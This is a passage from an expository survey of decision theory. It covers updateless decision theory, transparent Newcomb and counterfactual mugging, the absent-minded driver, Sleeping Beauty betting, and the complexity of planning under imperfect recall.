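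In transparent Newcomb, the probability of an empty box depends on what the agent would do with a full one. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. Weatherson's coin-and-demon game also violates the condition. If the player switches from Up to Down after tails, the term for tails rises from 17 to 22. But the demon can then infer heads when the player announces Up, so the term for heads falls from 110 to 20, and the total drops from 127 to 42.

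In *Updateless decision theories*, Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes between classes of fair problem. A theory that chooses among whole plans can fairly be judged on problems where the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any observation. A theory that updates first can fairly be judged only on problems where the payoff depends solely on what the agent does given the observations it actually gets.

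The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Omega rewards people on heads if they would have refused to pay on tails. The payoff after heads still depends on the plan for tails, but an agent that conditionalizes on tails will refuse anyway, which is also the best plan. Conditionalizing conflicts with the best plan only if an act's effect on the other terms outweighs its effect on the term for what the agent has observed.

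### Can looking still do harm?

A follower of EDT would pay to avoid seeing inside Newcomb's second box, but an updateless chooser, which sticks to the plan that was best in advance, has no reason to pay.

Ahmed and Salow's argument that having more plans to choose from can't hurt also holds here if the predictor responds only to the plan. A constant plan is then worth the same whether or not the agent can see the evidence, so the best plan with access is at least as good as the best plan without it. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan without looking is worth $900,000 and the best plan with looking is worth $900,100. The extra $100 comes from the 10% chance that the predictor makes a mistake, in which case the agent sees that the box is empty and takes the $1,000.

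In Weatherson's game, an updateless player who sees the coin will still announce Up every time and average 127, just as they would without seeing it. Seeing the coin doesn't help them, but it doesn't make them lose 85 either.

The predictor must not respond to the looking itself. Suppose she left the second box empty for everyone she expected to look. Always taking one box would then be worth a great deal to an agent that didn't look and very little to one that did, so the plans available with and without looking would no longer be comparable. Schwarz's agent at the window faces a predictor of this kind. Even an updateless chooser may have reason to refuse a look when others react to the looking itself.

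### Updateless decision theory

Philosophers had proposed choosing among whole plans before the name "updateless" existed. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the idea to David Gauthier's 1994 work and mention a similar procedure that Christopher Meacham published in 2010. Yudkowsky credits updateless decision theory to Wei Dai and Nesov.

Dai's original statement, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), describes the agent as an algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and returns an output. The world is a program that may run S at several points, and S may be unsure which of many programs the world is. S considers how those programs would run if it returned each possible output on input X, then chooses the output with the highest expected utility. A predictor that works out what S would do is part of the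 program, so S accounts for its output's effect on the prediction.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program of this kind. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands one way, the program asks S for the money. If it lands the other way, the program runs a predictor and adds $10,000 if the predictor predicts that S would pay when asked. With a perfect predictor, paying gives an average final balance of (0 + 10,100) / 2 = $5,050, and refusing leaves the agent with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as before.

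S never conditionalizes explicitly. If some of the programs never run S on input X and don't otherwise depend on its output there, they contribute the same amount to every option, so S can leave them out of the comparison, which has the same effect as ruling them out. In another of Dai's examples, the program draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls. S must give a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true color. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that conditionalizes. Nothing in the problem depends on what S would have answered after a white ball, so the condition for agreement holds.

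The first version of the theory chose one output at a time. Dai later replaced it with UDT1.1, which chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, defines both. In the first version, the agent has a probability for each way the programs might run if it returned a given output on a given input. In UDT1.1, it has a probability for each way they might run if it followed a given mapping. It picks the mapping *f* with the highest expected utility and returns *f*(X) when it receives input X.

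An example in *Updateless Decision Theory* shows the change. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent gives probability *q* to choosing $10 in the simulation. Then choosing $10 is worth 10*q* and choosing $20 is worth 20 × (1 − *q*), so the first version chooses $10 if *q* is above two thirds. If it reasons the same way however the coin lands, it chooses $10 in both cases, as it expected, even though choosing $20 in both cases pays more.

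Always choosing $20 is worth $20, always choosing $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed plans are worth nothing. An agent using UDT1.1 compares all four plans and picks always choosing $20. An agent that started from always choosing $10 and considered one change at a time would stay there, because either change would reduce its payoff to zero. Buchak's agent got stuck on the sure payoff in the same way, but because of its attitude to risk, whereas here the cause is that the payoff from each act depends on the other.

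Choosing among plans is not enough if the agent updates first. Suppose an agent in transparent Newcomb sees the million, conditionalizes on it, and then compares decision rules instead of acts. A rule that takes both boxes still looks $1,000 better than a rule that takes one, because the agent now treats the box as full under either rule. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that, to act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, an agent must choose a rule and must do so without conditioning on what it has observed.

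Soares and Fallenstein argue that whenever the two methods differ, agents that choose plans outperform agents that condition on their observations. An agent that chooses plans can always choose to act as if it had conditioned, but an agent that conditions can't always imitate the best plan. This is hard to dispute if performance means expected value under the prior. But an agent that has just seen tails may reply that it no longer cares about that, and the comparison doesn't address this objection.

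### The difficulty of conditioning on a plan

When we write P(s | f), we assume that the agent knows how probable each state is given each of its plans. In the examples so far, these probabilities came from the description of the predictor. *The Happy Dance Problem* shows how hard it can be to derive them from an agent's ordinary probabilities for acts and outcomes.

An agent has an even chance of receiving a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which is embarrassing. The money is worth $1,000 without the dance and $900 with it, and the money doesn't depend on whether the agent would dance. The agent expects that it probably would:

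| Outcome | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money and dance | 0.4 | $900 |

The agent should clearly plan not to dance. To reach this conclusion by conditioning, it needs one proposition to represent each plan. A candidate for the plan to dance is "either there is no money or I dance", which excludes only the second outcome. Conditioning on it raises the probability of money and a dance to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, for an expected payoff of $400. The matching proposition for the plan not to dance excludes only the third outcome. Conditioning on that one gives money without a dance a probability of 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, for an expected payoff of about $167, so the agent plans to dance.

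The mistake arises because both propositions are true whenever there is no money. Conditioning on either one removes only outcomes with money, and it removes more of them if the proposition describes the plan the agent thinks it is less likely to follow. Refusing to dance therefore seems to make the money less likely.

A natural repair, from Garrabrant's *Conditioning on Conditionals* (2017), changes only the probability of dancing given the money, setting it to 1 for the plan to dance and 0 for the plan not to. The probability of money stays at 0.5, so dancing is worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500. But the same repair gives the wrong plan in transparent Newcomb, where taking one box on seeing the million corresponds to dancing on seeing the money. There the plan really is connected to whether the money appears, but the repair holds the probability of a full box fixed and so recommends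 taking both boxes. The agent's probabilities for acts and outcomes could be the same in the two problems, so no method that uses only those probabilities can get both right.

*The Happy Dance Problem* proposes adding propositions about what the agent would do, such as "I would dance if I saw the money". Such a proposition is true or false even when there is no money. In the dance problem, the proposition is independent of the money, so conditioning on it leaves an even chance of money and the agent plans not to dance. In transparent Newcomb, the corresponding proposition is correlated with the million, so the agent plans to take one box. The post concedes that it has not explained where beliefs about these correlations come from. The correlations are hard to observe because a record of past games shows what people did with the box they saw, but not what the people with empty boxes would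 have done with full ones.

One objection in the discussion of the post is that an updateless agent should know it won't dance, so it shouldn't give dancing a probability of 0.4. But knowing itself better wouldn't necessarily help. If the agent is almost certain that it would dance, conditioning on the first kind of proposition makes refusing seem almost certain to lose the money, so it dances. If it is almost certain that it wouldn't dance, it refuses. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so the agent still needs some way to choose the better one.

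Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) avoid the difficulty in a simulation by telling the agent how the prediction depends on its plan. Their agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, can represent some of its uncertainty as a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. It also departs from conditionalization: when an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps the expected return from those histories as a constant in its later calculations. This is meant to keep its later evaluations consistent with its original ones.

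In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent's policy is a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The agent's expected reward is therefore

10 × (p(2α − 1) + 1 − α) + 1 − p.

Raising *p* from 0 to 1 changes this by 10 × (2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same. On average over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent chose optimally, taking both boxes below this crossover and one box above it. The crossover is higher than in the usual problem, where it is 0.5005, because the sure payment is a tenth of the prize instead of a thousandth.

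The experiment confirms that the program can optimize over policies, but it doesn't test the unusual updating rule, because the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses and knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. EDT would also take one box when the predictor is accurate enough, as the condition for agreement implies. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this but object that EDT does so without modeling the causal structure correctly.

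### What if the prediction has already been made?

The values above were calculated as EDT would, using the plan as evidence about the prediction. A causal evaluation also depends on when the predictor examines the agent. Suppose the agent makes a plan on Monday for a transparent Newcomb problem on Friday. If the predictor examines the agent on Wednesday, the plan adopted on Monday will influence what she finds. CDT then values the plan of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty at $900,100, and recommends adopting that plan if the agent can stick to it.

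If the predictor examined the agent on Sunday, the second box is full with a probability *p* that no later plan can change. Always taking both boxes is worth $1,000*p* more than taking only the second box when it is full and both when it is empty, so on Monday, as on Friday, CDT recommends taking both. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. CDT would not recommend a plan to take one box at any time after the agent's birth. They instead use an evidential standard for the best plan.

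Counterfactual mugging follows the same pattern. *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent. Before the scan, a follower of CDT would commit to paying. After the scan, it would refuse even before learning how the coin landed, just as it does after tails. So once the scan is in the past, CDT is dynamically consistent, and its recommendation after tails agrees with its own best plan. At any time before learning the result, a follower of EDT would agree to pay if it regards its choice as evidence about the scan.

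MacDermott and colleagues define an updateless version of CDT that takes one box in transparent Newcomb, because their model makes the prediction an effect of the agent's decision rule. The same theory defects against an exact copy of the agent in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither copy's rule causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein describe a related limit. A CDT agent that can rewrite its own decision rule would do so to do well against predictions that causally depend on the rewrite, but it would see no reason to change the rule against someone who is already using a copy of its original program.

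## What if the agent forgets, or cannot tell which decision it is facing?

Good's theorem and the case for planning to conditionalize both assume the agent has perfect recall. An agent that forgets may want to abandon the best plan even if nobody predicts its choices and it learns only what it expected to learn.

### Information sets and forgetting

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. Each branching point is either a decision or a chance event, and each path ends in a payoff. Decision points that the agent can't tell apart form an information set. The agent knows which information set it has reached but not which point in it, so its plan has to prescribe the same thing at every point.

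Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define recall in terms of the agent's experience, which consists of the information sets it has passed through and the acts it has chosen. Recall is perfect if, within each information set, the agent has had the same experience at every point. Suppose the racetrack agent hears the forecast, decides to travel to the track, and forgets the forecast before reaching the betting window. It can no longer follow the plan of betting only if a win is forecast, which was worth 0.16. The best it can do is decline the bet and get 0.

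An agent is absentminded if a single path can pass through the same information set more than once. On reaching the set, the agent can't tell whether it has been there before. The prisoner who could pay for a red light was in this position, because his captors erased his memory between rounds. It can also happen without memory loss, as with Piccione and Rubinstein's example of a motorist who can picture every intersection perfectly but can't work out that this is the seventeenth. The agent may also be an organization whose members share a goal but can't communicate, an interpretation that goes back to John Isbell in 1957.

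### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a driver sitting in a bar, planning his trip. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

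If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0. Randomizing helps because it gives him a chance of acting differently at the two exits. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing can beat every non-random plan only if the agent is absentminded.

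Now he reaches an exit, as he knew he would. Over many trips he would see the first exit every time and the second exit two times in three, so 3/5 of the exits he saw would be first exits. It seems reasonable for him to be 3/5 confident that this is the first. Suppose he reconsiders his plan, assuming that a new *p* will apply both here and at any later exit. If α is his probability of being at the first exit, the new plan is worth

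α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α = 3/5, his expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he stays at 2/3. He wants to exit more often because he may already have passed the dangerous exit.

But if he continues with probability 1/3, he should be 3/4 confident that he is at the first exit, and then the best *p* is 1/2. Only *p* = 4/9 is best given the belief it leads to. At the bar, the expected payoff of that plan is about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had.

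The conflict is even clearer if he cannot randomize. His best plan is then to continue at every exit, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice as much as the motel. But if this reasoning is correct, he would have followed it at the first exit too, so this must be the first exit, and exiting would be a disaster.

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between the principle that an agent shouldn't change its plan without new information or a change in preferences and the principle that it should always maximize expected payoff given its beliefs.

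### What does the driver control?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there, and not what he does at an exit where he isn't. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his two acts are worth

exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

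He has no reason to prefer either act, and so no reason to depart from his plan. This is true only if he expects to continue two times in three. If he expected to continue more often, he would prefer to exit, and if he expected to continue less often, he would prefer to continue.

Piccione and Rubinstein had described this approach themselves and proved that the best plan always passes its test. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to critics, they accept the approach as a plausible assumption, but not the only one. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when identical circumstances may arise later. Also, someone who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on orders. For example, an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them whether to fire.

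They also imagine that the driver follows a computer program at each exit. The program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, then lets the driver either accept this or replace the program, from then on, with one that continues with some other probability, such as 1/3. If the driver thinks he would have accepted the recommendation at an earlier exit, replacing the program is worth 1.8 and accepting is worth 1.6. However, a driver who expects to replace the program would know that he is at the first exit, because the replacement doesn't offer this choice, and he would then do better to accept. So letting the driver control later exits brings back the circular reasoning, but it doesn't give him a stable reason to abandon 2/3.

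Another worry about Aumann, Hart and Perry's solution is that the driver's indifference allows him to follow his plan but gives him no reason to. Schwarz notes in *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) that the driver is indifferent only if he is sure that he will use the planned probability of 2/3 at the other exit. But he should expect to be indifferent there too, so it is unclear what could make him sure.

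The driver's valuation of his plan also changes, from 4/3 at the bar to 1.6 at an exit. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains this kind of change with a passenger in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, which the passenger can't tell apart. At the start, the probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger is 2/3 confident that it is the first, so the probability of reaching the end is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

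A $30 ticket pays $100 if the car reaches the end. Buying it at the start has an expected loss of $5, while buying it at an intersection has an expected gain of about $3.33. A passenger can consistently refuse the ticket at the start and still plan to buy one at each intersection, even though the car is certain to reach an intersection. With that plan, the passenger buys two tickets on every trip that reaches the end and only one on half of all trips, so the expected gain, judged from the start, is $5.

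### Other ways to describe the driver's uncertainty

"I am at the first exit" and "I am at the second exit" are not states in Savage's sense, because a single trip can include both, and whether it includes the second depends on what the driver does at the first. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that we should model such problems so that no information set contains two decision points on the same path. His model replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first, who take each other's behavior as given. In the only equilibrium where they behave alike, both continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that nobody would think of the driver this way. They also object that the model has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an expected payoff of 2 that the driver can't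 achieve.

The driver's absentmindedness can also be part of the state. Suppose he may fail to notice the first exit, the second, both or neither, and that he drives straight past any exit he fails to notice. If he plans to continue, he always ends up at the motel. If he plans to exit, he gets home if he misses only the first exit, reaches the motel if he misses both, and otherwise ends up in the disastrous area. Exiting is therefore the better plan when

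4 × P(misses only the first) + P(misses both) > 1.

When he notices an exit, he learns that he won't miss both. If he did miss both, either plan would take him to the motel, so ruling that out doesn't change which plan is better. These states don't depend on his choice, and the conflict disappears. But this differs from the original problem, in which the driver sees every exit and only forgets it afterwards.

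To keep the original story, we can pair each of the three destinations with one of two times, the time at which he reaches the first exit and the time at which he would reach the second. Before the trip, the two times are equally likely whatever the destination. Seeing an exit rules out just one of the six combinations, that he has already taken the first exit and it is now the later time. If he conditionalizes on this, and assumes that he uses the same *p* at both exits, his expected payoff is

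V(p) / ((1 + p)/2) = 2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p).

This is highest when *p* is about 0.53, so he would regret committing to 2/3. As with Newcomb's transparent boxes, the conflict arises because the probability of the evidence depends on the plan.

### Sleeping Beauty

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. The best-known puzzle about them is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first awakening. She knows the procedure. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

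Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she was certain to wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3, because a third of the awakenings would follow heads over many runs of the experiment. The driver's belief of 3/5 is a thirder's belief, since it comes from counting the exits reached, as thirders count awakenings. A halfer who planned to continue two times in three would be 2/3 confident of being at the first exit.

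We can test these answers by offering Beauty a bet every time she wakes. How she values a bet also depends on her decision theory. Under CDT, she considers only the bet in front of her. Under EDT, she treats her choice as evidence that she makes the same choice whenever she wakes, so she counts the bet twice if the coin landed tails. The table gives the expected value of accepting each of two bets, and she accepts a bet if that value is positive.

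| | Lose 15 on heads, win 10 on tails | Lose 30 on heads, win 10 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to accept, judged on Sunday | +2.5 | −5 |
| Halfer with CDT | −2.5 | −10 |
| Thirder with CDT | +1.7 | −3.3 |
| Halfer with EDT | +2.5 | −5 |
| Thirder with EDT | +8.3 | +3.3 |

On Sunday, the best plan is to accept the first bet and decline the second. The halfer with CDT wrongly declines the first, and the thirder with EDT wrongly accepts the second. The halfer with EDT and the thirder with CDT follow the best plan on both bets.

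Tails leads to twice as many bets as heads, so the best plan gives tails twice the weight of heads. A thirder with CDT includes this factor of two in her beliefs, and a halfer with EDT includes it in the payoffs. A halfer with CDT leaves it out, while a thirder with EDT counts it twice and gives tails four times the weight.

A bookmaker can turn either mistake into a certain loss by adding a bet on Sunday. Piccione and Rubinstein, whose paper had included a problem with the same structure, give a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer with CDT accepts it whenever she wakes, so on tails she loses $2. If she has also accepted a favorable Sunday bet that loses $1.50 on heads and wins $1.70 on tails, she ends up 40 cents poorer on heads and 30 cents poorer on tails. The thirder with EDT will accept the second bet in the table, which in total loses 30 on heads and wins 20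 on tails. A Sunday bet that wins 28 on heads and loses 26 on tails also looks favorable to her, but with both bets she loses 2 on heads and 6 on tails.

The same pairings matter for the driver. Schwarz shows that a driver who follows EDT and reasons as a halfer values every *p* as he did at the bar, so he sticks to 2/3. If he follows EDT but reasons as a thirder, he arrives at 0.53, the figure from the six combinations of destination and time. If he follows CDT and reasons as a thirder, exiting and continuing tie at 2/3, as in Aumann, Hart and Perry. If he follows CDT, reasons as a halfer and expects to use 2/3, he values continuing at about 1.67 and exiting at 1.33, so he abandons the plan.

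Schwarz concludes that the driver has to be a halfer to avoid the paradox. That follows only if the driver's belief should leave the value of his plan unchanged. If it is enough that the belief doesn't lead him away from the best plan, he can also avoid the paradox as a thirder who follows causal decision theory (CDT).

### Is halving safe with EDT?

Halfers disagree about how to extend their view to other cases. If Beauty wakes and then learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads rises to 2/3 on David Lewis's version of halving but stays at 1/2 on double halving. The version that works with EDT generalizes double halving. On this version, Beauty rules out any complete course of events in which she would never have her present evidence, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

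Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues against a rule of this kind. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens, and sees the result of one fair coin on Monday and of another on Tuesday. When she sees heads, she can rule out only that both coins landed tails. The coins match in one of the three remaining possibilities, so her probability that they match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails, so she knows on Sunday that it will fall whatever she sees. A thirder would stay at 1/2, because half of the awakenings at which she sees heads belong to trials where the coins match.

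Conitzer (2017) argues in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that EDT doesn't always lead to the best plan. In a variant of the problem, he finds a set of bets that guarantees a loss for followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders. If he is right, a halfer can't defend strange beliefs as harmless by saying that EDT still leads to the best plan.

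Painting the rooms is enough to cause this kind of problem. Suppose Beauty wakes in a white or a black room, chosen at random, if the coin landed heads, and in one of each if it landed tails. When she sees a white room, even a double halfer gives heads a probability of 1/3, since half of the heads cases would have put her in a black room. If she also thinks she would choose the same way in a black room, the expected value of accepting the second bet under EDT is 1/3 × (−30) + 2/3 × 20, or about 3.3. She therefore accepts in either room, although the plan of always accepting is worth −5. EDT with halving avoids this loss only if her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one.

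### The best plan as an equilibrium

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define both kinds of belief for any problem with imperfect recall. Let *I* be an information set, and let P(h) be the probability that the agent's plan leads to decision point *h*. Generalized thirding gives each point *h* in *I* the probability

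P(h) / Σ P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the points in *I*. The sum can exceed 1, because one path may visit several of them. Generalized double halving assigns probabilities to complete paths *z* that pass through *I*:

P(z) / P(I),

where P(I) is the probability of reaching *I* at least once. Without absentmindedness, the two rules agree.

A plan is an equilibrium if an agent that expects to follow it would not prefer to do something else at any information set it might reach. Under CDT, the agent considers changing a single decision at one point. Under EDT, it considers changing what it does every time it visits the information set, while holding its behavior at other information sets fixed. This last assumption excludes cases like the white and black rooms.

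The best plan is always an equilibrium for EDT with double halving. The agent has to reach *I* before it can act there, so P(I) doesn't depend on what it does in *I*. Dividing by P(I) therefore can't change which act is best, and a change that looked like an improvement at *I* would also have improved the plan in advance.

For CDT with thirding, consider a small increase in the probability of some act throughout an information set. To a first approximation, its effect on the plan's value is the sum of the effects of increasing it at each point separately, weighted by the probability of reaching that point. For the driver, continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3*p* at the first exit and loses 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability *p*. The sum is

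(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p,

which is the slope of V. Thirding divides the same sum by the expected number of visits, 1 + *p*, so CDT prefers continuing exactly when a slightly higher *p* would improve the plan. At the best plan, no small change is an improvement.

Tewolde and colleagues credit Briggs, in 2010, and Oesterheld and Conitzer, in 2022, among others, with working out which beliefs suit which decision theory. The result for CDT goes back to Piccione and Rubinstein, and requires the information sets to form a partition of the decision points. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a case where they do not, and the best plan fails the test. He also shows that without a partition, an agent with more information may do worse, as happened when evidence overlapped in the clock example.

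The converse is false, because an equilibrium can be much worse than the best plan. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a driver with three exits who gets 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. Always exiting is an equilibrium for CDT with thirding. The driver is then certain that he is at the first exit, and continuing once would only take him to the second, where he expects to leave. Yet continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit would be worth 6 × (2/3)² × 1/3, or about 0.89. A driver who follows EDT avoids this equilibrium because he considers changing what he does at all three exits together.

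EDT can keep an agent on an inferior plan when the decisions belong to different information sets. In another of their examples, an agent chooses left or right and later, having forgotten its choice, chooses left or right again. It gets 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice, and 0 for a mixture. If it expects to choose left both times, changing either choice alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. Replacing the 2 with a million would make no difference. These equilibrium results therefore show that an agent already following the best plan has no reason to deviate from it, but not that an agent following another plan will switch to it.

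### How hard is it to find the best plan?

A computer can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the tree if the agent has perfect recall, but the problem is NP-hard if recall is imperfect. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The value of a plan is a polynomial in the probabilities of its acts, as in the driver's 4*p* − 3*p*². Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that any polynomial can arise this way, so finding the best plan is as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over the permitted probabilities. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even without absentmindedness.

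Equilibria are easier to find, at least for CDT. An equilibrium for CDT with thirding is a plan whose value has no upward slope in any direction, so a computer can look for one by repeatedly making small improvements. This takes polynomial time if a rough approximation is enough. At very high precision, the problem is among the hardest in a class called CLS, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Finding an equilibrium for EDT is at least as hard, because every equilibrium for EDT is also one for CDT.

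Tewolde and colleagues study these problems partly because designers may have reasons to make AI agents forgetful. In one example, an AI assistant takes over when a human driver makes a serious error. It has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules forbid it to store information about the driver. Many copies of an agent may also run at once without sharing what they know. For example, a company might want copies of a recommendation system on users' phones to show different content so that it can learn what users like. Identical copies can do that only by randomizing. Designers may also test an agent in a simulation before using it in the real world, where it won't know what it did in the test.

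### Can self-locating beliefs replace EDT?

An agent that can't tell whether it is real or simulated is in the same position as the driver. Neal used this uncertainty to argue that CDT can recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this idea extends if the simulations need not exist and are only a model of how the prediction depends on the agent.

They start with a predictor who is right 75 percent of the time. One can model her as tossing a fair coin. On heads she fills the opaque box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. Heads leads to one decision and tails to two, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder is 1/3 confident of being the simulation, so under CDT, taking one box is better by

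1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

This agrees with the best plan, since taking one box is worth $750,000 in advance and taking both is worth $251,000.

Other kinds of dependence need more simulations. In another example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. She believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

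F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore treat herself as one of seven equally likely decision-makers, six of them simulations. Under CDT with these beliefs, she has three equilibria:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff, judged in advance |
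|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is her best plan, but the second is her worst. CDT accepts both because the slope of the plan's value is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Modified beliefs therefore make the best plan acceptable to CDT, but not the only acceptable plan.

Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists when the dependence is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If the dependence is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it, and their best plans approach the best plan for the original problem. For any differentiable dependence, the paper gives a rule for self-locating beliefs that doesn't involve simulations, and the best plan is again an equilibrium for CDT.

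The approach can fail when the expected payoff jumps suddenly as the agent's probabilities change. Suppose a predictor knows the agent's probability of taking one box and fills the opaque box exactly when that probability is at least 0.9. The best plan is to take one box with probability exactly 0.9, which is worth $1,000,100. CDT accepts a randomizing plan only if both acts look equally good. Some self-locating beliefs might make them look equal when the transparent box contains $1,000. If it contained $2,000, the best plan would still be 0.9, but the same beliefs would make taking both boxes look better. For CDT to accept the best plan in both cases, the agent's beliefs about where it is would have to change with the amount of money in the box, which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief allows.

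## Should an agent follow the plan that was best before it learned more?

When the racetrack has a sponsor who rewards restraint, never betting is the best plan, with an expected value of 0.30 under the prior, but an agent that conditionalizes on a forecast of a win will want to bet. Neither judgement is mistaken, and no theorem so far implies that an agent should perform an act now because it was part of the plan that was best earlier. In a 2021 blog post, Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to choose for someone who had to pick a whole plan at once. Schwarz describes a scenario in which, according to some forms of CDT, a plan is rationally choosable but not rational to carry out.

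### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Philosophers classify agents by how they handle this kind of conflict. A naive agent plans never to bet, without foreseeing that it will change its mind and bet when it hears a forecast of a win. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from its last decision. It foresees that it would bet, so it rules out never betting as a plan it can't follow and settles for one worth 0.16. It would pay up to 0.14 in advance to be barred from the betting window. A resolute agent plans never to bet and keeps to that plan, so it gets the full 0.30 without paying to be barred.

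A commenter on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that philosophers call sophisticated agents dynamically consistent because they never make a plan they later abandon. These agents are inconsistent in the economists' sense, because they prefer to bet after the forecast even though they would have preferred not to before it.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. Supporters of resolute choice don't think a resolute agent acts under compulsion. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes past decisions in general this way. Someone who acts on a past decision is in rational control at the time, and the decision seems to have authority over what they do. It doesn't set off a mechanism that later forces them to act.

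It is harder to say where this authority comes from. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys two kinds of argument. One is that it can be rational not to reconsider a settled question. This fits someone who would waste an afternoon rethinking their route at every corner, but it doesn't help much at the betting window, where reconsidering takes a moment and clearly favors the bet. The other kind evaluates ways of deliberating and recommends following the most beneficial one, even against one's present preferences.

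The second kind of argument is that an act is rational because it is good to be disposed to do it. In a 2022 blog post, Schwarz describes how an agent facing Newcomb's problem might come to reason this way. The agent might first want to bind itself to take one box, and then want to become an agent that blindly makes whatever choices successful agents make. Finally, instead of copying them blindly, it might choose an act because successful agents are disposed to choose it. This last idea leads to a family of theories that includes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory.

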